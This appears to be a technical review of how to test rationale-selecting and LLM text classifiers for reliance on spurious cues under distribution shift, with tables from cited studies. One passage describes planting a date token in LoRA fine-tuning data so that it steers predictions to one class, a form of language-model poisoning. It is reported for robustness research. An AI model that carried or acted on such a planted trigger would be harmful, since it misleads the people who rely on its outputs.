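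As with the invariance penalty, development data that contain the spurious cue are little help in choosing $\lambda$. In the punctuation test, every version of BERT had an F1 of at least 0.99 on reviews with the familiar cue, but on the flipped set a higher $\lambda$ clearly helped when the marks came from people. A developer who suspects a particular cue can remove it from a few hundred development texts and tune on those, without new marks.

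The random-token control needs more training runs but no annotation beyond the human marks. It should have its own search for $\lambda$ and at least as many runs as the version with human marks, because the differences between runs can be larger than the effect. A developer can first try the control on a small marked sample, using as many random tokens as people marked. If the random tokens improve the classifier as much as the human marks do, the money for marking the rest of the collection would probably be better spent on more labels or a cheaper form of regularisation.

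## Testing a rationale classifier under shift

A held-out set from the training source can't show whether a classifier relies on a spurious token, so a fuller test adds three shifted test sets and runs a full-text classifier on all four.

### Four test sets and a control

For a classifier that predicts the smell score of a beer, the sets could look like this:

| Test set | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
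| In-distribution | Held-out reviews from the training source | The gueuze review as written |
| Flipped | Reviews in which the suspected cue points to the wrong label | A beer that smells good, with an unkind closing line |
| New domain | Reviews of something else, with the same kind of label | Hotel reviews labelled for cleanliness |
| Irrelevant text added | In-distribution reviews with an extra sentence that has no bearing on the label | The gueuze review plus "The tea looks horrible." |

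If the developer can insert the cue, as with an actor's name, the flipped set should come with two other versions of each text for comparison, one without the cue and one with a cue that matches the label. Grunenwald and colleagues tested film reviews this way, and averaging over the three versions hid most of the ordinary classifier's reliance on names. If the cue is a natural part of the text, like the closing line, the developer has to collect reviews in which it conflicts with the score. The set needs many examples of each label, which rules out the marked beer reviews.

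The full-text classifier should have the same encoder and training data as the predictor, along with any extra help that the rationale classifier gets, such as edited texts or an invariance penalty. Otherwise, a gain could come from the extra help and not from selecting tokens, as was still possible after the punctuation experiment.

Another easy control is a classifier given randomly selected text of the same length. In *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025), BERT models given 15 random sentences from each scientific article did reasonably well, sometimes better than models given the whole text. When training drew new sentences each time and the final label came from a vote over ten samples, random selection did about as well as a trained evidence selector. A selector that can't beat this control adds little to accuracy, although its rationales may still be easier to read.

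The developer needs a large test set to detect small differences in accuracy. At an accuracy of 85 percent, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 200 texts and 1.1 with 1,000. The developer also needs several training runs and, if they used the first shifted set to choose settings, a second one with a different cue.

### Inserted sentences in five tasks

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough test with irrelevant text. It compares a full-text BERT with two rationale classifiers, each built from two BERT encoders. The information bottleneck method samples a selection during training and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring text at test time. SPECTRA computes the best-scoring selection within a budget, without sampling.

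The five tasks were checking facts (FEVER), answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (MultiRC), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and judging the look of beers and the cleanliness of hotels from reviews. The selectors picked whole sentences in the first three tasks and individual tokens in the two review tasks.

Chen and colleagues inserted text only at test time. They used three kinds: a string of random words, a random sentence from Wikipedia, and a sentence written to mislead. For the reviews, the misleading sentence expressed the opposite sentiment about something irrelevant, such as "The tea looks horrible." in a positive beer review. For the other tasks, they created the misleading sentence by altering the claim or question. For example, they changed the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married" to "Jason Bourne was unmarried". Inserting this sentence leaves the correct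 label unchanged.

They used two measures of the rationale besides accuracy. One is its F1 against human rationales, before and after the insertion. The other, the capture rate, is the share of the inserted text that the selector picks:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{\text{inserted tokens in the rationale}}{\text{all inserted tokens}},$$

averaged over the test texts. For selectors that pick sentences, it is the share of texts in which the selector picked the inserted sentence. An ideal selector has a capture rate of zero.

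Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered every model's scores by only about 1 to 2 points, so a developer who tested only with these would learn very little. The table shows the effect of the misleading sentence, averaged over insertion at the start and at the end. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and percentage accuracy for the rest, with the drop in brackets. Some drops differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded scores.

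| Task | Full-text classifier | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 (12.8) | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 84.0 → 76.5 (7.6) |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 (7.7) | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 63.8 → 63.3 (0.5) |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 (28.1) | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 65.5 → 45.5 (20.0) |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 (34.3) | 93.8 → 88.0 (5.8) | 95.4 → 89.7 (5.7) |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 (20.2) | 94.0 → 59.3 (34.8) | 94.5 → 51.3 (43.2) |

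The beer result supports rationale selection most strongly. The full-text classifier fell below 68.9 percent, the score for always predicting the more common label, while both rationale classifiers stayed near 90 percent.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the drops in score that rationale classifiers are generally more robust on four of the five tasks. The scores after insertion support a weaker conclusion. On SQuAD, the full-text classifier still scored higher than both rationale classifiers, and on FEVER it scored higher than SPECTRA. On MultiRC, all three ended within a point of each other. The rationale classifiers started with lower scores on these tasks, which left less room for a drop. A developer should therefore compare the final scores as well as the drops.

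On FEVER, Chen and colleagues also sorted the texts by what the information bottleneck selector had picked when the sentence was at the start of the passage:

| Selected | Share of texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real evidence, not the inserted sentence | 32% | 91.1% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |
| Inserted sentence only | 22% | 73.6% |

Accuracy was highest when the selector selected the right tokens. Texts in which the evidence is easy to find may also be easier to classify, so the differences in accuracy don't measure the effect of selection alone. The predictor can often predict the correct label without the evidence, as the 77.7 percent in the third row shows.

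### Why selection failed on hotel reviews

Chen and colleagues traced the hotel failure to the selector's tendency to pick adjectives. They inserted "My car is" followed by an adjective and counted how often the information bottleneck selector picked that adjective. It did so 98.5 percent of the time when the adjective was "dirty" or "clean", and 50 percent when it was "old" or "new". In beer reviews, where they inserted "The tea is" followed by "horrible" or "fabulous", it picked the adjective only 20.5 percent of the time.

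The words "dirty" and "clean" determine a cleanliness score, and the selector picked them regardless of what they described. When it picked "dirty", the predictor had little other text to offset that word, because the rationale was only about 15 percent of the review. The full-text classifier still had every other remark about the room. This would explain why selection made the damage worse.

The comparison with beer changes both the noun and the adjective, so it can't show which mattered. Another test suggests that the beer result did not depend on an unusually easy sentence. When Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence about a carpet that looked "really ugly" or "beautiful", the information bottleneck method fell to 83.1 percent and the full-text classifier to 61.6 percent.

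The capture rate was a poor indicator of the hotel failure. It was only 18.4 percent for the information bottleneck method and 31.6 percent for SPECTRA, but a selector with a low capture rate can still pass the classifier the one word that could reverse its prediction. One inserted sentence was "My car is very filthy.", which is six tokens, counting the full stop. A selector that picked only "filthy" would have a capture rate of 17 percent. For token-level rationales, a more informative measure is how often the selector picks the word that carries the misleading opinion.

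### The position of the sentence

On SQuAD, the F1 of the information bottleneck method fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence was at the start of the passage, but only to 72.1 when it was at the end. FEVER showed the same tendency, and on both FEVER and MultiRC the capture rate fell as the sentence moved towards the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had learned where evidence usually appears in each dataset.

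The worst position may therefore differ between datasets. In a later study of MultiRC and film reviews, inserted words had more effect near the end. A test should put the sentence at the start, middle and end, and report each position separately, since the SQuAD average (56.5) describes neither case well.

### Selectors trained on human rationales

One might expect a selector that has learned from human marks to skip a sentence about someone else's marriage. Chen and colleagues trained the information bottleneck selector with and without such marks. (SQuAD has none, so they used the sentence containing the answer.)

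| Measure, without marks → with marks | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human rationales | 36.9 → 50.6 | 15.8 → 36.1 | 86.2 → 99.5 |
| Score on original texts | 87.8 → 90.2 | 65.4 → 68.7 | 77.1 → 86.5 |
| Score with inserted sentence | 82.6 → 81.4 | 63.6 → 63.7 | 56.5 → 56.5 |

The marks improved the rationales and the scores on original texts, but the selector also picked the inserted sentence more often. The capture rate rose from 35.8 to 58.7 percent on MultiRC, and from 56 to 88 percent on FEVER with the sentence at the start.

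Chen and colleagues describe the result as a loss of robustness because the drops in score became larger. But the drops grew mainly because the marks raised scores on ordinary texts. Scores on texts with an added misleading sentence hardly changed, so the marks did little harm.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found the same preference for inserted text in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*. Their selectors, trained on human marks alone, picked 60 to 92 percent of the inserted tokens but only 8 to 18 percent of the others. They point out that people mark the text that bears on the question, and that the inserted sentence is a reworded version of that question. A selector trained on these marks therefore learns to look for text that resembles the question, and the inserted sentence resembles it closely.

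### Training the selector to skip inserted text

Chen and colleagues' remedy is augmented rationale training. To train the selector to avoid irrelevant text, they insert two random Wikipedia sentences at random positions in each training passage and add a loss that penalises the selector for picking them. The method needs no human annotations and no knowledge of the misleading sentences in the test. The table gives accuracy before and after a misleading sentence is inserted.

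| Classifier | FEVER, ordinary training | FEVER, with the remedy | MultiRC, ordinary training | MultiRC, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 87.8 → 82.6 | 87.6 → 87.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 65.8 → 65.5 |
| The same, with human marks | 90.2 → 81.4 | 90.0 → 86.1 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 70.3 → 65.7 |
| Full-text, with human marks | 91.9 → 77.1 | 91.8 → 78.7 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 69.3 → 64.8 |

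The drop shrinks most, by 4.9 points, for the selector with human marks on FEVER. The article's text gives 5.9, but its table doesn't support that figure. The full-text classifier in the last row also learned to recognise irrelevant sentences, but it gained much less on FEVER, probably because those sentences were still in its input. This is fairly direct evidence that hiding text from the predictor helps when the selector can identify what to hide.

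As expected, the share of FEVER texts in which the selector picked the real evidence and skipped the inserted sentence rose, from 31.8 to 65.4 percent without human marks and from 11.3 to 63.5 percent with them.

Chen and colleagues did not report results for the remedy on hotel reviews, where it was most needed. FEVER passages also come from Wikipedia, so the selector had to learn to recognise off-topic sentences. In a hotel review, a Wikipedia sentence stands out by its style alone, and learning to skip it may not help the selector skip "My car is very filthy." Sentences from reviews of other products would probably train the selector better.

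For each training text, Zhang and colleagues added a copy containing a misleading sentence of the same kind as in the test, and trained the selector directly to keep everything except that sentence. They compared this approach with a full-text classifier trained on the same copies. The table shows accuracy on texts with an inserted sentence, or F1 for SQuAD.

| Model and task | Full-text, ordinary training | Full-text, trained on the copies | Selector trained to skip |
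|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 62.6 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| BERT, FEVER | 78.9 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 62.8 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 76.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 83.0 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 81.0 | 90.4 | 91.4 |

The selector outperforms a full-text classifier trained on the same texts in every row, by 2.4 points on average. Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the copies, and with RoBERTa the selector adds only 0.7 to 2.2 points. On MultiRC and FEVER, the selectors let through at most 6 percent of the inserted tokens. On SQuAD, where people had rewritten the test sentences, they let through 16 percent with RoBERTa and 28 percent with BERT.

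These selectors kept over 95 percent of the original text, so they act more as filters than as explanations. Adding human marks to the training reduced this to between 14 and 24 percent and mostly kept the accuracy, although RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiRC fell from 85.1 to 82.5. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one kind of insertion, which they knew in advance.

### Moving to a new domain

Inserting text leaves the original evidence in the input, but in a new domain the selector has to recognise evidence in vocabulary it may never have learned. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested two designs in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. HardKuma trains an LSTM selector and predictor together, using a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones while still providing gradients. FRESH starts with a BERT trained on the full text, keeps the tokens with the highest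 attribution scores, and trains a new BERT on those tokens alone.

The experiments used six sets of reviews: SST and IMDB (films), Yelp (mainly restaurants), and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. Each classifier was trained on one set and tested, without retraining, on two others. The table gives F1 averaged over the classes and five training runs, using the attribution method that usually worked best for FRESH.

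| Training → test | Full-text LSTM | HardKuma | Full-text BERT | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDB | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| SST → Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB → SST | 77.5 | 73.6 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Average of six Amazon pairs | 55.3 | 54.9 | 63.2 | 60.5 |

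Chrysostomou and Aletras call the rationale classifiers comparable to full-text ones because the difference was not statistically significant for 9 of 12 pairs with HardKuma and 5 of 12 with FRESH. But with only five runs, a test can easily miss a real difference. On the first pair, HardKuma scored 6.2 points below the full-text classifier, and this difference was not significant because HardKuma's F1 had a standard deviation of 15.1 points between runs. A developer who trains such a classifier once could get a much worse result than the average.

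The size of the gaps is more informative. HardKuma scored 2.6 points below the full-text LSTM in the training domain and 2.2 points below it in new domains. For FRESH, the average gap grew from 2.9 points in the training domain to 5.4 in new domains, but the new-domain gap was only 2.7 without the two pairs trained on Yelp. Selection lowered scores by a few points nearly everywhere, and the gap did not clearly shrink in new domains, as it would if rationales transferred better than full texts.

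The table also shows why the control needs the same encoder. The two full-text classifiers trained on SST differ by 12.4 points on IMDB reviews, a larger gap than most of the effects of selection.

Training on Yelp hurt performance the most. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that the selectors learned words specific to that domain from its 476,000 training reviews. In the film comment "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the model trained on Yelp gave the most weight to "behavior", a word more relevant to restaurant reviews, while the models trained on films gave more weight to "funny".

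Selectors also carry over the rationale lengths they learned in training. HardKuma trained on Yelp selected about 11 tokens from both Yelp and IMDB reviews. On SST extracts, which average 17 tokens, it selected 14 percent of the text, or two to three tokens, while HardKuma trained on SST selected 57 percent of the same extracts. Length can't explain FRESH's score of 59.3, because Chrysostomou and Aletras set its rationale length to suit the test domain. Another attribution method scored 69.8 on that pair, so the usually preferred method was a poor choice there.

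Standard faithfulness scores would not have revealed these failures. They measure how much a model's prediction changes when the highlighted tokens are removed from the input, or when only those tokens are kept. The scores often rose in new domains, but so did the scores for randomly chosen tokens. The faithfulness scores correlated significantly with FRESH's accuracy in only 4 of 18 combinations of training and test data.

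### Rationales that change while the prediction stays the same

Inserted text can change a classifier's rationale without changing its prediction, and an accuracy test will not detect this. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for meaningless insertions with this effect and found them for all five rationale classifiers they tested, on five datasets. The selectors tended to drop evidence they had previously picked and instead pick inserted words, punctuation or passages about the wrong aspect.

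BERT encoders and training on human marks did not prevent this, and neither did adversarial training, which adds altered texts to the training data to keep predictions correct. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) developed this training and greatly reduced the success rate of attacks on predictions. When Zhang and colleagues trained with altered texts from that paper, the rationales remained about as easy to disturb, and in one case became easier.

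The search had full access to the trained models, so it shows what an attacker could achieve, not how often ordinary additions would disturb a rationale. To measure the ordinary case, a developer can take the texts from the insertion test whose prediction stayed the same and calculate the share of originally selected tokens that the selector still picks. Overlap with human marks is a poor substitute because the overlap score can stay the same when the selector switches from one marked phrase to another.

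### Newer encoders

These tests used BERT, RoBERTa or older networks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' experiments with a newer encoder. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) is a large evaluation on shifted data, but its models write free-text explanations instead of selecting tokens.

A stronger encoder may not do better. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* reports that replacing a small GRU with BERT lowered the basic model's rationale F1 for smell from 41.8 to 32.0. It attributes the drop to BERT's many layers, which mix information between tokens until their vectors are very similar, so the selector has difficulty separating evidence from filler. In 48 percent of the test reviews, the BERT version predicted the right label from a rationale that contained at most a fifth of the marked tokens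 and was at least 30 percent punctuation and function words. These results come from ordinary test data, and how such a selector responds to inserted text remains untested.

### Reading the results together

Each test set gives an ambiguous answer alone, but combinations of results narrow down the cause.

| Result | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good overlap with human marks, poor accuracy on the flipped set | The cue is in the rationale beside the evidence, or the predictor misuses the right words | Delete the cue from the rationale and predict again |
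| Poor overlap, good accuracy on every set | The selector found other valid evidence, or encodes the label in its choice of tokens | Delete the apparent evidence and keep the other tokens in place |
| Good accuracy on the flipped set, large fall with inserted text | The selector picks words that resemble evidence, whatever they describe | List the inserted words that it picks |
| Larger fall than the full-text classifier in a new domain | The selector misses unfamiliar evidence or picks too little text | Give the predictor the tokens that people marked |
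| The same fall as the full-text classifier | Selection is probably not the cause | Add training data from the new domain |

The combination in the first row is easy to overlook because a single spurious token barely changes overlap scores. Suppose people marked 15 tokens and the selector picked all of them plus an inserted comma. Its F1 is 97, but the prediction may depend on the comma. Developers also often measure overlap only on reviews from the training source, where the selector may behave better than on the flipped set. They should mark some of the shifted texts as well.

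For the second row, high accuracy is not reassuring, because Liu and colleagues found that a predictor can classify accurately even when the selector picks trivial patterns. If the prediction stays the same after everything a person would count as evidence is deleted, the selector is probably signalling the label to the predictor through its choice of tokens.

Marked texts from the shifted sets also help to separate the selector's errors from the predictor's. If accuracy recovers when the predictor reads the human rationale instead of the selected one, the selector is causing the errors, and retraining the predictor won't help much. If accuracy stays low, the predictor may be relying on the wrong words within the rationale, or human rationales may differ too much from the selected ones it was trained on. The developer can check for this second problem by first running the same comparison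 on the in-distribution set. If the predictor already does badly there with human rationales, the test can't show whether the selector is causing the errors under shift.

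## When the classifier is a large language model

Instead of using a selector and predictor, a developer can now give a large language model the text and ask it to choose among the possible labels. The model may never have trained on the developer's dataset, so it has had less chance to learn that dataset's spurious tokens. But it can still rely on cues from its earlier training, and the prompt includes the whole text rather than a selected rationale.

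### Language inference without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from language-inference pairs and measured how well eight language models could still label them. They report the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c},$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance, or one third for three labels. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9 percent on intact MNLI pairs and had an $R$ of 63, so it still labelled about 68 percent correctly without nouns.

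The comparison dataset is ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models and so left fewer cues.

| Model | MNLI, intact | Share kept without nouns | ANLI, intact | Share kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
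| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The large models follow the same pattern as RoBERTa, except for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. It kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI, but this is one model tested on 400 pairs per dataset.

MNLI might have been in the models' pretraining data, so to rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Of these, 168 imitate MNLI's style and 148 avoid its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Without nouns, the eight models kept 50 to 75 percent of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs and 37 to 57 percent on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not" and "no", the order reversed in all seven models tested, which kept 42 to 59 percent on the MNLI-style pairs and 62 to 74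 percent on the others.

These experiments show that the models use the cues when most of the other evidence is gone, but not that the cues decide the answer when the pair is intact. Every model scored at least 93 percent on the intact pairs without cues, so the models can also label such pairs without them.

Some models also tended to give a single answer when texts were damaged. With nouns removed from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87 percent of them the same label. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept 22 percent of its above-chance performance. Subtracting each label's average score across the test set raised this to 49 percent. A developer who sees a prompted model fail on shifted data can try this correction first, because it needs no labelled data.

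### Changing one irrelevant word

A more direct test changes an irrelevant word and keeps the evidence the same. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They ran every summary twice, changing only the patient's gender in the prompt. The answer changed in 9.7 to 53.5 percent of cases, depending on the disease. The rate was highest for hypertension, and for diabetes it was 35.1 percent. Because the summary itself was not edited, the prompt may have contradicted a word like "she" in one of the two runs. This could have made the model less stable, but it is not a reason to change the diagnosis.

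Instructions did not solve the problem. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings corrected 12.9 percent of its wrong answers and made 2.8 percent of its right answers wrong. Because right answers were much more common, this left 126 fewer right answers overall. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 35.7 percent of the wrong answers and made 47.5 percent of the right ones wrong, although some of these may have been counted as errors only because they were in the wrong format.

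Sakib and colleagues' own method compares the model's preference for "yes" or "no" at an early layer and at the last one. If the preference has grown, the method strengthens it. If a preference for "yes" has not grown, the method weakens it, and if the preference has reversed, the method doesn't change the answer. This corrected 17.7 percent of wrong answers and made 1.3 percent of right ones wrong. With the method in use, changing the gender still changed 38.0 percent of answers for hypertension. The method also needs access to the model's layers, which most hosted services don't provide.

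Fine-tuning can add new spurious tokens. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They inserted a date into training texts so that it appeared with one class. According to the paper's project page, the base model assigned 14,003 of 25,000 texts to class 0. A model trained with a date tied to class 0 assigned 24,686 texts to class 0, and one trained with a date tied to class 1 assigned only 512 to class 0. These figures come from the most extreme setting, which had the largest share of altered training texts. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* describes the same weakness in experiments with Llama-3, OpenELM and Snowflake Arctic models.

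In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues found that stronger spurious correlations often, but not always, made fine-tuned models worse on synthetic tasks.

### Graders and reward models

Developers also use language models to grade text. A reward model scores responses, and developers train other models to produce responses with high scores. The reward model learns from pairs in which people chose one response and rejected the other, so it is in effect a classifier of pairs. Length, headings or a confident tone can act as spurious cues.

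*DynaCF* (2026) tests for this by rewriting the chosen response $y^+$ to remove such a cue while keeping the content. With $R$ now the reward model's score for a response to prompt $x$, and $y^-$ the rejected response, the margins before and after the edit are

$$m = R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-), \qquad m' = R(x, y') - R(x, y^-),$$

where $y'$ is the edited response. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.5. If removing the headings lowers the first score to 1.2, the margin falls from 0.5 to −0.3, and the headings had decided the preference.

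Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran controlled tests on five reward models. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. They also added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to questions on which a model normally scored the correct answer highest. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

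The results for length depended on the model. An older reward model built on DeBERTa favoured long answers to maths questions. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent this, penalised long correct answers so much that they sometimes scored short wrong ones higher. (Another language model had lengthened the answers, so some of the penalty may reflect clumsy rewriting.)

Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by finding the average difference between the internal vectors for long and short answers, then removing that direction from every vector. They tested this by having each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to a maths question. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The gain may have been small because the correlation was weak to begin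 with. The same method did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right.

A model's preference for a feature such as structure is not always a mistake, because people may share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model graders favoured structured responses in 89.5 percent of comparisons and verbose ones in 60.1 percent. It also found that models and people disagreed in over half of the comparisons for vague or jargon-filled responses. Correcting for one cue may not be enough, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated cues and that training pressure can move from one to another.

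Ravuru and Srivastava applied *UNMASK*'s search for patterns to RewardBench2, a benchmark for testing reward models. They searched each of its six parts separately and found these links, among others:

| Part | Pattern in the response | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 |
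| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.83 |

In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests.

This part of the study tested no reward model, so it shows correlations in the data but not that any model uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava say that the search recovers known reward-model biases, but the Focus results point the other way, because a model that favoured long responses would lose points there. An apology may also be real evidence in the safety part, where a refusal is often the right response. The table does show that a reward model could get part of its benchmark score from surface cues.

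### Llama as a rationale selector

A language model could also select the rationale for a smaller classifier. In an appendix to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their small GRU selectors. They tested Llama in two ways, prompting it with two worked examples and fine-tuning it on the labels without marked rationales. The table shows F1 against rationales marked by humans. The small selector in the table is the shared encoder trained with an attacker, which picked about 10 percent of the text.

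| Task | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | Small selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: look | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Beer: smell | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| Beer: palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Hotel: location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Hotel: service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

The small selector scored highest on three of the six tasks. The comparison is rough because Llama chose its own rationale length, and length strongly affects F1. When the small selector picked 20 percent of the text, its F1 for look rose to 82.7.

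The prompted Llama model made a familiar mistake when asked about a beer's look. It quoted the review's praise for the beer's taste and aftertaste, then the closing remark "overall, a good beer". It had only two examples to show what "look" covers, whereas the small selectors had learned from thousands of labels for one aspect. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably make this mistake less often.

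Liu and colleagues did not report Llama's accuracy, because about half of the fine-tuned model's responses on some hotel tasks contained no clear label. They also did not train a predictor on the text that Llama selected. The experiment therefore measures the plausibility of Llama's rationales, but does not show whether they would make a smaller classifier more accurate under shift. Liu and colleagues also suggest using a small selector to clean the texts on which a large model is fine-tuned, but they did not test this.

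*Learning to Explain* (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark supporting tokens in about 6,000 film-review extracts, guided by 30 examples that people had marked. It kept only the extracts for which Claude also predicted the correct label. This filter does not check whether the marked tokens are spurious. A model might correctly call a review positive because it mentions Spielberg, and the extract would then be kept with a spurious token marked.

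A developer has to pass only the quoted tokens to the predictor, in training and in use, to keep the guarantee that unselected tokens can't contribute through their own content. The developer should also check that each quotation occurs in the text. The language model doesn't learn from the predictor's errors, so the two can't develop a code as jointly trained modules can. But the language model reads the whole text, and if it chooses a label first, it may quote only the words that fit. The predictor would then receive only the praise from a mixed review. Asking for "everything about the smell" is safer than asking for "the evidence that this review is positive".

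### Written explanations

A language model can also explain its label in its own words, for example "the reviewer enjoyed the earthy aroma". Many papers call this a rationale too, but the model still reads the full text. An explanation written after the label cannot affect it. If the explanation comes first, the label depends on both the explanation and the full text, so a kind closing line in the review can still change the prediction without appearing in the explanation.

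Training on such explanations might still teach a model to use better evidence. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* with six models of 140 to 774 million parameters from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families. For natural language inference, they trained the models on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI examples, with or without human-written explanations. They then tested them on HANS, on pairs that people had edited to change the label, and on SNLI pairs where the usual cues give the wrong answer.

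With little training data, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust. With more data, explanations lowered accuracy on the difficult SNLI pairs for every model except the larger BART. They also made both T5 models less accurate on HANS at every amount of data. Ross and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions. Those results were more mixed, but explanations again tended to hurt most models when training data were plentiful. Within each family, the larger model benefited more, so these results may not hold for today's much larger models.

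In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B, and placed the explanation before the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and each of the 18 datasets had 20,000 training examples. Compared with fine-tuning on the answers alone, adding explanations raised accuracy on all four maths datasets and both sets of school science questions, but lowered it on 11 of the other 12 datasets. Those 12 include the sentiment, topic and language-inference tasks, which are closest to what a rationale classifier does.

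Explanations improved calibration more often than they improved accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 90 percent confident about a group of texts but gets 70 percent of them right, its calibration error is 20 points. Zhu and colleagues took ten answers per question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. Explanations reduced the average calibration error on 12 of the 18 datasets. According to the line Zhu and colleagues fitted to the results, explanations improve calibration unless they lower accuracy by more than about 6 points.

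They also found that harder tasks gained more from explanations, and they gave a formula that predicts the change in accuracy from the accuracy of a model trained on answers alone. The formula is printed with a plus sign, which would mean that explanations always help. Their results require a minus sign, and with it the predicted gain falls to zero when the answer-only model reaches about 84 percent accuracy. Many sentiment classifiers exceed that on ordinary test data, so explanations would be more likely to lower their accuracy than to raise it.
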